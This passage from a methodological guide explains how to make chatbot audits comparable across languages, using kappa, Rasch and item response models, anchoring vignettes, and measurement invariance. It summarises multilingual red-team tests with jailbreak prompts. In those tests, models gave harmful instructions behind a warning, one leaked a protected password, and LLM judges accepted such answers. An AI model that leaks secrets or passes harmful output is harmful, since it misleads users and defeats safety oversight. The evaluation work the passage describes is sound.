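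*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Japan's team compared its own verdicts with an LLM judge's on 400 answers from each of two models. The kappas below are calculated from the team's counts.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both said acceptable | 319 | 370 |
| Only the humans said unacceptable | 40 | 19 |
| Only the LLM judge said unacceptable | 0 | 0 |
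| Both said unacceptable | 41 | 11 |
| Same verdict | 90% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.52 |

For Model 1, the humans rejected 81 of the 400 answers, or 20.25 per cent, and the LLM judge rejected 41, or 10.25 per cent. If their verdicts had been unrelated, both would have accepted an answer 0.7975 × 0.8975 = 71.6 per cent of the time, and both would have rejected it 0.2025 × 0.1025 = 2.1 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 73.7 per cent, and kappa is (90 − 73.7) ÷ (100 − 73.7) = 0.62.

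Raw agreement was higher for Model 2, but kappa was lower. Kappa is the better measure here because the LLM judge identified 41 of 81 unacceptable answers from Model 1 and only 11 of 30 from Model 2. The humans could see the LLM judge's verdicts while they worked, so the true agreement may have been lower for both models.

But kappa also depends on how common faults are, which makes it hard to compare between countries. Country A's raters catch 90 per cent of faults and wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound answers. Measured against perfect verdicts, they would have a kappa of 0.85 if 30 per cent of the answers were faulty, but 0.61 if only 5 per cent were, even though they would be equally good in both cases. Publishing the whole table of verdicts is therefore more informative than publishing kappa alone.

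A more serious limitation for a multi-country audit is that kappa calculated within each country doesn't show whether raters in one country are stricter than raters in another. A pair of lenient Greek raters and a pair of strict Dutch raters can both have a kappa of 0.9.

### Linking the countries

To compare the Greek team with the Dutch one, the groups need something that connects their marks. Psychometricians often use the many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* and *Rating the Raters* (2026) both describe. For an audit with only two verdicts, it can be written as

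log(chance of "sound" ÷ chance of "faulty") = system's quality − question's difficulty − rater's severity

If an average rater would call 30 per cent of a chatbot's answers faulty, a rater who is half a unit more severe would call 41 per cent faulty. If the average rater would call 10 per cent faulty, the more severe rater would call about 15 per cent faulty. Severity therefore makes more difference when a chatbot does badly or the questions are hard.

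The model can separate the raters' severity from the answers' quality only if the ratings overlap. If Greek raters mark only Greek answers and Dutch raters mark only Dutch ones, the statistician could assume that every Greek rater is one unit more severe and every Greek answer one unit better, and the model would fit the marks equally well, no matter how many were collected this way.

Bilingual raters are one way to create an overlap. Suppose several people who read both Greek and Dutch re-mark 100 answers already marked by the Greek team and 100 already marked by the Dutch team. They find 30 faults in each set, where the Greek team found 24 and the Dutch team 33. The gap of 9 faults between the national teams would seem to come from the Dutch team marking more strictly, though with samples this small it could also be partly chance.

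But a bilingual rater who has lived in Rotterdam for twenty years may judge Greek answers by Dutch standards or miss a subtle mistake in their weaker language. The groups should look for several bilingual raters, ideally including some who grew up in each country.

Groups that can't find enough bilingual raters can use anchoring vignettes, a method from survey research. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) describe it in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, for concepts such as political freedom, where people may understand the same question differently. They asked respondents to rate both themselves and hypothetical people in short descriptions on the same scale. Everyone read the same descriptions, so differences in those ratings showed differences in how people used the scale.

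For an audit, the vignettes could be made-up chatbot answers about an invented country where voters must register at least 20 days before an election. Every rater sees the rule and scores the seriousness of each fault from 1 to 5:

| Chatbot's answer | Rater in Athens | Rater in Utrecht |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the registration office's opening hours | 2 | 1 |
| Says voters must register 25 days before | 3 | 2 |
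| Says voters can register until 10 days before | 5 | 4 |

Suppose each rater gives a real answer a 3. The answer in Athens is then as serious as the second vignette, while the one in Utrecht falls between the second and the third, so the Dutch answer was probably worse despite the identical marks. King and colleagues correct the ratings either by simple recoding like this or with a statistical model that costs less to administer.

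Vignettes can make ratings comparable across countries only if raters apply the scale to them as they do to real answers, and if the vignettes mean the same thing in every country. Setting them in an invented country helps keep the meaning the same, because raters can't rely on knowledge of their own election rules, but the text still needs careful translation. At two minutes each, twenty vignettes would take each rater about 40 minutes.

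Vignettes with known faults can also serve as a calibration set, but they may overstate raters' skill because they supply the correct rule. In a real audit, much of the difficulty is finding that rule.

### How V-Dem combines expert ratings

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, uses these devices on a large scale. It has over 4,200 country experts, according to *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026). The experts score aspects of democracy on scales with a few ordered categories, mostly for countries they know well. One expert's 3 for Brazil may not mean the same as another's 3 for Poland.

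As V-Dem's *Methodology* explains, some experts therefore score several countries, and some also score hypothetical cases. These overlaps allow a statistical model to estimate how each expert uses the scale. In simplified form, the model is

chance that the expert gives score *k* or lower = Φ(*γ*ₖ − *β* × *z*)

*z* is the true level in the country, which nobody observes directly. *γ*ₖ is the threshold at which this expert moves from score *k* to the next, so a strict expert has higher thresholds. *β* is the expert's reliability, and Φ turns the result into a probability. An expert whose scores hardly follow *z* gets a low *β* and has little influence on the estimate of *z*.

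The model estimates all these quantities together and repeats the calculation many times. V-Dem publishes a best estimate for each country with a range of uncertainty, which is wider when the experts disagree or there are few of them.

V-Dem's *Download the data* page warns that comparing index values from different versions of the dataset can be misleading. Experts join, leave and revise their old scores, and each revision can shift the estimates. Audit groups that repeat a test with new raters will have the same problem, so they should keep some of the old raters, or at least the old vignettes, for the next round.

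Another weakness, which Maerz points out, is that V-Dem's experts don't record the facts behind their scores. Without that record, a statistical model can adjust for an expert's severity but can't show whether the expert knew about a particular event. Raters in an audit can easily do better by writing one line of explanation for each score and saving the source they checked.

Most audit groups have far too few raters to estimate separate thresholds for each person. They can still use the design by having every rater mark the same twenty vignettes and raters in two countries mark the same hundred answers, then comparing simple averages.

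### One LLM judge for every language

Having one language model mark all the answers is a cheaper way to use the same rater everywhere, and it can read thousands of answers in every language overnight. But the model may be stricter in some languages than in others. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* notes that established guidance treats an automated scorer as one more rater, whose agreement, severity and fairness have to be shown.

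Government AI institutes, led by Singapore, looked at this in a joint test whose full report came out in June 2025. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and produced over 6,000 translated prompts. The full English set had 251 prompts that tried to trick a model into breaking its instructions ("jailbreaks"), 148 about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some languages got only part of the set.

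Singapore ran the tests, and a third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Institutes with speakers of each language then marked the answers by hand. The human markers found an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's acceptable. Most other languages did slightly worse than English, but all were within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. Both models were weakest against jailbreaks. The results come from a single run and were available in outline by February 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

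Human raters and the LLM judge disagreed on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers, 15.0 per cent of Telugu, 10.6 per cent of Mandarin, 8.9 per cent of Farsi, 8.3 per cent of French, 6.7 per cent of Korean, and no more than 5 per cent in each of the other four languages. An audit that relied on the LLM judge would therefore have introduced more error into the Japanese results than into the English ones.

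The most common reason was that a model began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The LLM judge often accepted such answers. In Telugu, it accepted step-by-step instructions for a deepfake advertising campaign because a short discussion of ethics followed them. In French, it rated a secret as safe when a model that was supposed to protect the password "Delta012" said that it couldn't reveal the password but that the password was not "Delta012".

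The judge's errors also went in different directions. In Farsi, it missed refusals unless they came at the start of an answer. In Japanese, it recognised only 67 of the 152 refusals that human raters found in one model's answers. In Kiswahili, Kenya's team found that it reported many more refusals than people did. An audit that used only the judge to compare refusal rates would have understated how often the models refused in Farsi and Japanese, and overstated it in Kiswahili.

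Four South Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and they sometimes reconsidered their verdicts after seeing the LLM judge's. This may have corrected some mistakes, but it also made the human verdicts less independent of the LLM's. Vij and colleagues estimate that over 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers, so up to a fifth came from the marking.

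### What the later tests changed

The institutes' next joint test applied some of these lessons. It examined AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in each of nine languages. The institutes used two LLM judges instead of one and kept their verdicts out of the raters' main spreadsheet. Australia, Japan and South Korea also checked Singapore's marks for the English answers, so raters from four countries looked at some of the same material.

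People disagreed with the LLM judges much more than in the earlier test. The disagreement rate ranged from 15 to 36 per cent across languages for one judge and from 23 to 41 per cent for the other. The agents' tasks were harder to assess and all the models were different, so the increase doesn't show that the judges had got worse. Hiding the judges' verdicts probably also removed some of the artificial agreement found in the earlier test. Both judges were usually more lenient than people but stricter in Mandarin.

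The raters differed in how readily they chose "NA" when they couldn't tell whether an agent had behaved safely. This affects the pass rate, which is the number of passes divided by all tasks, including those marked NA. Suppose an agent passes 70 of the 156 tasks, fails 66, and is borderline on the other 20. A rater who marks all 20 as NA will report a pass rate of 45 per cent, while one who decides every case and passes half of the 20 will report 51 per cent. The groups should either leave NA tasks out of the calculation or publish them as a separate result.

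*IndicSafe* appears to show much better agreement. GPT-4o judged 60,000 answers from ten models, and 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of them. The average kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators was about 0.64, almost as high as the 0.67 among the annotators. GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi, with Telugu at 0.63. By type of prompt, it was highest for harmful instructions, at 0.71, and lowest for deliberately ambiguous prompts, at 0.56.

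These kappas can't be compared directly with the disagreement rates in the joint tests. Given how often GPT-4o used each of the four labels, a kappa of 0.64 corresponds to disagreement on roughly 24 per cent of answers. That is more than in any language in the first joint test, though that test had fewer labels. *IndicSafe* does show that an LLM judge can come close to the level of agreement between people.

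That level is still too low to support some of Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's conclusions. They found that only 12.8 per cent of prompts received the same label in all 12 languages, and treat this as evidence that the models behave inconsistently. But if a model's answers were equally safe in every language, and GPT-4o labelled each one correctly 85 per cent of the time, all 12 labels would match for only about 14 per cent of prompts (0.85¹²), assuming its mistakes were independent. Its mistakes probably cluster on the same difficult prompts, which would make matches more common, but some of the apparent inconsistency must still come from GPT-4o's mistakes.

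An audit group can use an LLM judge to sort the answers, but people should mark a random sample in every language, including answers that the judge accepted. In the Japanese data, every disagreement about acceptability was over an answer that the judge had accepted, so a group that checked only the flagged answers would have found no errors.

### Errors and real disagreements

All of these corrections assume that each answer has a right verdict. That is reasonable when raters check a registration deadline, but less so when they judge whether a refusal is polite enough or an answer is harmful, because those standards can differ between countries.

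Vij and colleagues report that the models tended to avoid direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a blunt "no" can seem rude. In Farsi, they often explained the problem first or suggested a legal alternative. If raters in every country counted only an explicit "I can't help with that" as a refusal, the models would look less safe in Farsi, even when they gave no harmful help.

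Not every such difference should be put down to culture, though. When asked about denying girls an education, a model strongly condemned the idea in English. In Farsi, it said that girls could benefit from education and disagreed only subtly with the user. The guidelines allowed this, but the Canadian team that marked the Farsi answers thought that such a mild reply could reinforce sexist beliefs. A rule that excused indirect answers as local politeness would have hidden this concern, which came from a speaker of the language.

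Raters can often separate mistakes from real disagreements by exchanging their reasons. If a Greek rater accepts an answer but rejects it after seeing the current election law, the first verdict was a mistake. If the rater still accepts it after seeing the law, the disagreement is about standards. The pattern of agreement also helps explain why raters differ. When raters agree closely within each country but consistently differ between countries, they probably hold different standards, or their teams received different training. When they disagree as much within a country as between countries, the problem is more likely to be the marking guide.

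Groups can reduce the problem by splitting a question such as "Was this answer acceptable?" into parts. Raters in every country can use the same rule to mark whether an answer gave the user working instructions, since that is largely a matter of fact. A local rater has to judge whether a native speaker would understand the answer as a refusal, but the results can still be compared. Whether the answer was appropriate is a local judgement, so the groups should publish each country's verdict rather than an average.

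If raters can record only one verdict, the data can miss disagreements about standards. In the joint test, the rater of the Cantonese answers followed the guidelines strictly. One answer explained how to make AI-generated videos of a public figure to spread fake news, but it included a warning, so the guidelines required the verdict "acceptable". The rater thought this was questionable, which we know only because the Canadian team described the objection in its comments. A second box for the rater's own verdict would have let the teams count how often raters disagreed with the guidelines, and in which languages.

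## Statistical tests of whether scores mean the same thing

Auditors can translate questions carefully and agree on a common marking guide before they collect scores. Survey researchers also run statistical tests on the scores afterwards, to see whether the questions seem to have worked the same way in every country. Auditors can use some of these tests, but most require far more respondents than the number of chatbots in an audit.

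### Three levels of invariance

The usual test starts from a factor model, which splits the score on each question into parts:

score = intercept + loading × construct + error

Suppose raters score chatbots' answers from 1 to 5. The construct is how well a chatbot informs voters, on a scale where the average chatbot is at 0. On a prompt about registration deadlines, the English intercept is 3, so an average chatbot gets a 3. The loading is 0.8, so a chatbot one unit better than average gets 3.8. The error is whatever else affects that one score.

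If the Greek translation is vague, the Greek intercept might be only 2.5, and the two chatbots would score 2.5 and 3.3. The better one would still lead by 0.8, but both would look half a point worse in Greek without being any worse at informing voters. If the Greek loading were only 0.4, the lead would shrink to 0.4, and even the gap between the chatbots' scores would not be comparable across the two languages.

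Researchers distinguish levels of measurement invariance by how much of this model is the same in every group. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, set out which comparisons each level permits. Applied to an audit, the levels look like this:

| Level | What must be the same in every language | Comparison it permits between languages |
|---|---|---|
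| Configural | Which prompts reflect the construct | None |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Relationships, such as whether one chatbot's lead over another is larger in English than in Greek |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels, such as whether chatbots do worse in Greek than in English |

*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that if configural invariance fails, either the questions measure different constructs in different groups, or different sets of questions measure the same construct. Leitgöb and colleagues also list strict invariance, which requires equal error variances, but most researchers skip it because it allows no further comparisons.

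To run the test, researchers fit the model several times, each time requiring more of its parameters to be equal across groups, and check how much worse it fits the data. They commonly accept the stricter version if the comparative fit index, a standard measure of fit, falls by no more than about 0.01. Significance tests are less useful here because in a large sample they reject the stricter version over differences too small to matter.

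Surveys rarely reach full scalar invariance, so researchers have looked for weaker standards that might be enough. With partial invariance, at least two questions must have the same loadings and intercepts across countries, and the others may differ. Some simulation studies found that this isn't enough, while a more recent one found that it works under various conditions. With approximate invariance, the model lets every loading and intercept vary slightly from country to country. This works well when many small differences cancel out, and less well when the differences are large or systematic, as they would be if one language had a poor translation. Researchers also disagree about what a failed test should mean for comparisons between countries.

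### One prompt that is harder in one language

Many audits mark answers only as passed or faulty, and item response models suit that kind of data better. The simplest is the Rasch model for rater severity without the rater:

chance of a pass = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A system with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of passing a prompt with a difficulty of 0. If a mistranslation makes the prompt one unit harder, the chance drops to 50 per cent. If two out of ten such prompts are mistranslated in this way, the average pass rate falls by (2 × 23.1) ÷ 10, or about 4.6 percentage points. An auditor would report this as a language gap, although the system is equally able in both languages.

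This is differential item functioning (DIF), and its effect varies between chatbots. A chatbot with an ability of 3 would pass 95 per cent of the time on a sound prompt and 88 per cent on a mistranslated one, so the same two mistranslations would lower its score by only 1.4 points. Mistranslated prompts can therefore change the gap between the scores of two chatbots tested in the same language.

A slightly more complex version of the model multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by the prompt's discrimination, which is how sharply the prompt separates good systems from bad ones. With a discrimination of 2, the one-unit mistranslation would lower the chance of a pass from 88 to 50 per cent. Muthén and Asparouhov (2014), in *IRT studies of many groups*, show how the two kinds of model relate. Discrimination corresponds to the loading, and difficulty depends on the loading and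 on a threshold that replaces the intercept. If every prompt has the same discrimination and difficulty in all languages, the test has scalar invariance.

Translated AI tests often fall well short of that. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about a hundred open models on 250 maths problems in 11 languages and 400 multiple-choice questions in seven. They set aside the questions whose difficulty ranking was steadiest across languages and checked the rest for DIF against English. Of the questions checked, an average of 48 per cent of the maths problems and 32 per cent of the multiple-choice questions had become significantly easier or harder, after allowing for the language's overall difficulty. For the multiple-choice questions in Swahili, the figure was 69 per cent. A typical shift in a flagged question changed the chance of a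 correct answer by roughly 38 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the question's difficulty.

Discrimination varied even more. On a scale where 1 means that the maths problems rank identically in every language and 0 means no agreement, agreement across languages was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. In terms of the factor model, this makes even metric invariance look doubtful. Dhar and colleagues repeated the estimates with separate halves of the models and got similar results within each language, which suggests that a hundred models were enough to estimate discrimination well.

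The order of the models was much more stable. Dhar and colleagues selected half of the maths problems based on their difficulty in one language, and that half ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full test did in another language. The correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.88 for the multiple-choice questions. A third or more of the questions can shift without changing a ranking much, but all the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and translation may affect the leading chatbots differently.

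### Anchor items

An auditor cannot tell whether a prompt is unusually hard in Swahili without knowing how capable the chatbot is in Swahili, and the only evidence of that is how it does on the prompts. Bechger and Maris (2014), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, argue that the data can show how much harder one question is than another, but not how difficult a question is on its own.

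Suppose a chatbot passes prompts A and B 73 per cent of the time each in English. In Swahili, it passes A 73 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent. B has certainly become one unit harder relative to A. But the chatbot may be equally able in both languages, with B one unit harder in Swahili, or it may be one unit less able there, with B unchanged and A one unit easier.

An auditor can resolve this ambiguity by assuming that certain prompts, called anchor items, are equally hard in every language. The auditor uses them to estimate the chatbot's ability and measures the other prompts against them. The result depends on the choice of anchor. Using A implies that the chatbot is equally good in both languages and B is unusually hard in Swahili, while using B implies that the chatbot is worse in Swahili and A is unusually easy in that language.

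Ercikan and colleagues recommend that test developers choose anchors by judgement, picking questions that everyone recognises as measuring the construct and that together represent the content of the test. All groups answer these anchor questions, and the results help put the more culture-specific questions on the same scale. Other researchers select anchors from the data. Dhar and colleagues, for example, chose the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least. A statistical search can find stable questions that nobody would have suspected, but it can't show whether they are stable because they are sound or because they share a fault.

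The alignment method does not require choosing anchors. It first fits a separate model to each country, with every loading and intercept free to differ. It then sets each country's average and spread to minimize the remaining differences between questions, favoring a few large differences over many medium-sized ones. If eight prompts are half a unit harder in Greek than in English and two are two units harder, alignment will estimate that the chatbots are half a unit weaker in Greek and that the last two prompts have a DIF of 1.5 units.

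Muthén and Asparouhov used alignment on 17 civic knowledge questions that 14-year-olds in 14 countries had answered in 1999 and 2009. The data clearly failed the usual tests of metric and scalar invariance. After alignment, a third of the thresholds and 11 per cent of the loadings still differed significantly. The average was 22 per cent, just under their suggested rough limit of 25 per cent for trustworthy results, and their simulations supported comparing the countries' averages. In earlier simulations with 60 countries, trustworthy results required about 1,000 people per country and differences in at most 20 per cent of the parameters.

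Alignment fails when most of the questions shift by the same amount in the same direction, because it then classifies the shifted questions as normal and the unshifted ones as outliers. In the Greek example, a translator with a stiff, formal style might have made eight prompts half a unit harder, while the chatbots were just as able in Greek as in English. The method would wrongly give the same answer as before.

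### Unsafe answers in ten languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used an item response model to study how AI models respond to harmful requests. They put 315 prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million answers. The configurations came from 16 models in five families, most of them run at four settings that control how much the answers vary. GPT-5.2 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as safe. Their model is

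log-odds of a safe answer = *a* × [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)]

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *θ* | How safely the model answers in general |
| *δ* | How much better or worse this model is in this language |
| *β* | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English |
| *γ* | How much harder the language makes prompts overall |
| *τ* | How much harder this prompt is in this language, beyond *γ* |
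| *a* | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are zero. *τ* is the DIF, which Zhang, Patel and colleagues call the cross-lingual safety gap.

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English, although earlier research had found that safeguards work worst in languages with little training data. The 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Settings of the same model are not independent evidence, and with one setting per model, 6 of 16 models did worst in English. On a different set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, including eight GPT configurations that hadn't done so on the first set.

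Across all its configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers 22 per cent of the time in English and 12 per cent in Bengali. The researchers found signs that it had misunderstood the request in about 2 per cent of its answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Leaving those answers out changed its rates by less than one percentage point, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why it looked safer in Bengali. Audit groups should therefore not assume that English speakers always get the best service.

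Translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in *τ*. On three of the four automatic measures of translation quality, better translations had slightly smaller gaps. Native speakers' ratings of 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali had almost no link with gap size, but they found noticeable problems in only 11 per cent of those translations, so most prompts had little mistranslation that could have affected the gap. Translation still matters, because the 50 largest gaps included six serious mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. In one Bengali prompt, a word for illegal drugs had been translated as the word for medicine, so a model could have given a harmless answer about a pharmacy and still received an unsafe score.

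Some prompts with perfect translation ratings also showed extreme gaps. Native speakers reviewed 30 of them and judged that 12 didn't carry over culturally, including one that mentioned the US Social Security number. The sample is small, but such prompts probably needed adapting as well as translating.

The marking may also account for some of the gaps. On the 100 prompts with the largest gaps, three AI judges disagreed about whether an answer was safe 18 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent elsewhere. Two of the researchers checked GPT-5.2's scores against their own on 30 answers per language, with help from native speakers in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They relied on Google Translate for the other languages, so their perfect agreement with GPT-5.2 in Swahili is weaker evidence of accurate marking than it appears.

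### How well the 40 anchors worked

All the estimates of *τ* depend on the choice of anchors. Zhang, Patel and colleagues first tried a standard procedure that removes questions with DIF step by step. Once they had excluded prompts that nearly always or nearly never got safe answers, no prompt passed in all ten languages. They then used the 40 prompts with the least sign of DIF as anchors, whose gaps only had to be close to zero, not exactly zero. A separate statistical check still found that these anchors had one kind of DIF in an average of three of the nine other languages, compared with 5.6 for the other prompts.

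They also simulated data in which they knew which prompts had DIF. Each figure in the table is the share of the 40 chosen anchors that had DIF when half of all the prompts did.

| How the faulty prompts differ | Faulty anchors | With anchors picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Half harder, half easier | 4% | 50% |
| A mix like the one in the real data | 27% | 50% |
| All harder | 60% | 50% |

If the faults make some prompts harder and others easier, the method works very well. If they all make prompts harder, it does worse than picking anchors at random, because the faulty prompts give similar results and so look stable. The middle row is less reassuring than it seems because its mix of faults comes from the study's own estimates, which already depend on the anchors, as Zhang, Patel and colleagues acknowledge.

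The choice of English as the reference language also matters. When the researchers refitted the statistical model with each of the other languages as the reference, the ranking of the AI models stayed much the same. But two reference languages typically shared only about 55 of the 100 prompt and language combinations with the largest gaps. An audit group that used such a list to decide which prompts to remove would remove rather different ones depending on its reference language.

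Including *τ* improved the statistical model's predictions of answers that the researchers had held back. Its accuracy rose from 0.89 to 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when they held back a whole family of AI models, the full statistical model scored 0.83, while a simple table of how often other AI models had failed each prompt in each language scored 0.86. This should encourage groups that can't fit a complicated model, since the table takes no special software.

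In *Extending Item Response Theory for Efficient and Meaningful Multilingual Evaluation*, Lior, Frostig and colleagues (2026) fitted a related model, Multilingual-IRT, to the answers of 25 AI models on a knowledge test in 29 languages. It predicted missing answers with 11 to 16 per cent less error than the best method based on plain accuracy rates. It also flagged possible translation errors in all 28 languages other than English, while the simpler methods flagged them mostly in a few. Those methods may confuse a language in which AI models do badly with one that has many bad translations.

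### Harder prompts or weaker systems

Multilingual-IRT and similar methods are good at finding prompts that stand out from the rest in their language. They are much less help when every chatbot does worse on every prompt. Here are two explanations for the same drop in Swahili:

| | English | Swahili, if the prompts are harder | Swahili, if the system is weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's ability | 1 | 1 | 0 |
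| Prompt's difficulty | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of a pass | 73% | 50% | 50% |

Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the chance of a pass, so both explanations fit the data equally well. Adding more prompts or chatbots would not show which is correct if they all showed the same drop. Statisticians call this an identification problem. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook describes a more general form, in which quite different accounts of what a test measures can predict exactly the same scores.

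The problem is worse for AI systems than for people. In a school test, we can meaningfully compare how a Swahili speaker and an English speaker with the same knowledge of maths do on a question. An audit tests the same chatbot in both languages, and its ability may depend on the language. Dhar and colleagues point out that this makes matching systems by ability across languages ill-defined. They could test for DIF only by assuming that their anchors were sound.

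Researchers who fit these statistical models have to attribute the average drop either to the difficulty of the questions or to the ability of the AI models, and they don't all make the same choice. Zhang, Patel and colleagues include a term for the language, *γ*, in the prompts' difficulty. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) compared roughly 80 AI models in English and 13 other languages. They assume that a translated question is exactly as hard as the original, so any difference between the languages counts as a difference in the models' ability. On general knowledge questions, they report that models were 0.79 units more able in English on average, enough to turn a 73 per cent chance of a correct answer in English into 55 per cent in another language. If they had attributed this gap to difficulty, the same data would have shown that the questions were 0.79 units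 harder in the other languages.

The choice can determine whether an audit finds anything. Suppose every chatbot gives Swahili speakers worse answers by the same amount. In a model like that of Zhang, Patel and colleagues, *γ* could absorb the whole drop, leaving the chatbots' own language terms, *δ*, at zero. A league table based on *θ* and *δ* would then show no chatbot doing worse in Swahili. Controlling for language in this way would remove from the results the harm that the audit set out to measure.

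An audit group should therefore keep the unadjusted gap in its report and look outside the scores for the cause, starting with its pretests and any second translations. If Swahili speakers found the prompts clear and natural, the "harder" prompts are tasks that chatbots do badly in Swahili.

The answers often suggest why scores differ between languages. If a chatbot is asked how to register to vote and explains how to join a political party, the question was probably translated badly, or the chatbot misinterpreted a good translation. A new translation is unlikely to help if the chatbot answers the right question but gives last year's deadline. Ercikan and colleagues recommend combining DIF statistics with expert review, because the statistics alone don't show what caused a difference or what to do about it.

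### What a group testing four chatbots can do

Winsteps' *DIF*, a user guide for a program that fits Rasch models, suggests about 1,000 respondents per group to test pass-or-fail questions for DIF, and 30 for an informal comparison. Four chatbots are far too few for either. Running each one 250 times would produce 1,000 answers, but from only four systems, so one chatbot's peculiarity could still look like a fault in the prompt.

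A group could get more respondents by running its prompts on thirty or more open models before the audit and looking for prompts that give unusual results in one language. This is cheap if a script or an LLM judge can mark the answers. Small open models may fail at tasks that the big chatbots handle easily, so the group should use the results only to choose which prompts translators reread.

Simple comparisons are enough for the audit itself. Suppose a group runs each of ten prompts ten times on four chatbots in both English and Greek, which gives 40 answers per prompt in each language. Before testing, the group picks prompts 1 to 4 as anchors because bilingual reviewers are confident that these prompts work the same way in both languages.

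| Prompts | Faulty in English | Faulty in Greek | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (anchors) | 28 of 160 | 36 of 160 | 5 |
| 5–8 | 33 of 160 | 43 of 160 | 6 |
| 9 | 8 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 35 |
| 10 | 11 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 40 |
| All ten | 80 of 400 | 128 of 400 | 12 |

The gap on a single prompt has a standard error of roughly 10 points, so individual gaps of less than 20 points aren't worth interpreting. Prompts 9 and 10 clearly stand out. The group should first check whether all four chatbots do worse on them, because if only one does, the prompt is probably not the cause. It should then read the prompts and the answers.

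Suppose the Greek version of prompt 9 turns out to ask about joining a party instead of registering to vote. The group should drop that prompt, which leaves a gap of 9 points. Prompt 10 is translated well, but the chatbots give an outdated rule in Greek and the current one in English. The group should keep this prompt because the difference is a real failure by the chatbots. Dropping both prompts because both have DIF would reduce the gap to 6 points and remove the audit's most important finding.

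On the anchors alone, the gap is 5 points with a standard error of about 4.5, which is too uncertain to tell whether the chatbots are worse in Greek. The anchors may also be too narrow. Reviewers tend to feel surest about simple prompts, such as working out a date from a rule stated in the prompt, and a chatbot can do that well in Greek while knowing little about Greek elections. A group that wants to rely on an anchor-only score needs more anchors, and they have to cover the audit's main subjects. It also has to choose them before it sees the results, or it could pick those that give the answer it prefers.

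The group can also work out how flawed its remaining prompts would have to be to explain the gap. A prompt with a fault rate of 20 per cent in English would have a rate of about 40 per cent in Greek if the Greek version were one unit harder. To create a gap of 9 points, about four of the nine remaining prompts would need an unnoticed flaw of that size. This seems unlikely if reviewers have checked the prompts carefully. A single flawed prompt could explain a gap of 2 points, so a gap that small would be weak evidence of a real difference.

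Another quick check is to leave out each prompt in turn to see whether the conclusion depends on any one of them. Ercikan and colleagues advise paying more attention to the size of such effects than to statistical significance. They also note that DIF in individual questions doesn't always change the total score, since some questions may be harder in one language and others easier, so the differences can cancel out.

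A group can also compare two gaps instead of interpreting one. Zhang, Fei and colleagues did this to test whether models answer questions about a culture better in its own language. They took the score gap between languages on questions about local culture and subtracted the gap on general questions, which removes any weakness in the language that affects both kinds of question equally. In the local language, models usually did worse on general questions and had mixed results on cultural ones, but after the subtraction the local language had an advantage in 98 per cent of the combinations of model and language.

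Translation may have produced some of that advantage. The general questions were translated from English into the local language, and the cultural questions from the local language into English. If translation makes questions a little harder, it lowers local-language scores in the general set and English scores in the cultural set, and the subtraction adds the two effects. A penalty of about 0.4 units each way would produce the reported average advantage even if models knew the same things in both languages. Native speakers had removed poor translations of the cultural questions, so the real penalty was probably smaller. The advantage was also larger for models developed in the region, which translation wouldn't explain.

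An audit group testing four chatbots can apply the same subtraction to ordinary fault rates, as long as the rates aren't close to 0 or 100 per cent. To avoid the translation problem, it should write half of the general questions and half of the local ones in English first, and the rest in Greek first.

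## Whether countries may be compared when the tests fail

Surveys that cover many countries usually fail the test for scalar invariance, the level that permits comparing averages. The civic knowledge test in 14 countries failed it, and the Self-expression values index of the World Values Survey did worse. *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (Rudnev, 2016) describes an attempt to test the index across countries in which the statistical models did not converge, meaning that the software never settled on a set of estimates. Rudnev blames the number of differences between countries.

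*A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (Sterner, Pargent and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found researchers rarely run these tests, so many published comparisons were made without them. The paper suggests this is because the usual test doesn't show why invariance has failed. Researchers still have to decide what to do with the scores.

### How PISA handles questions that don't fit

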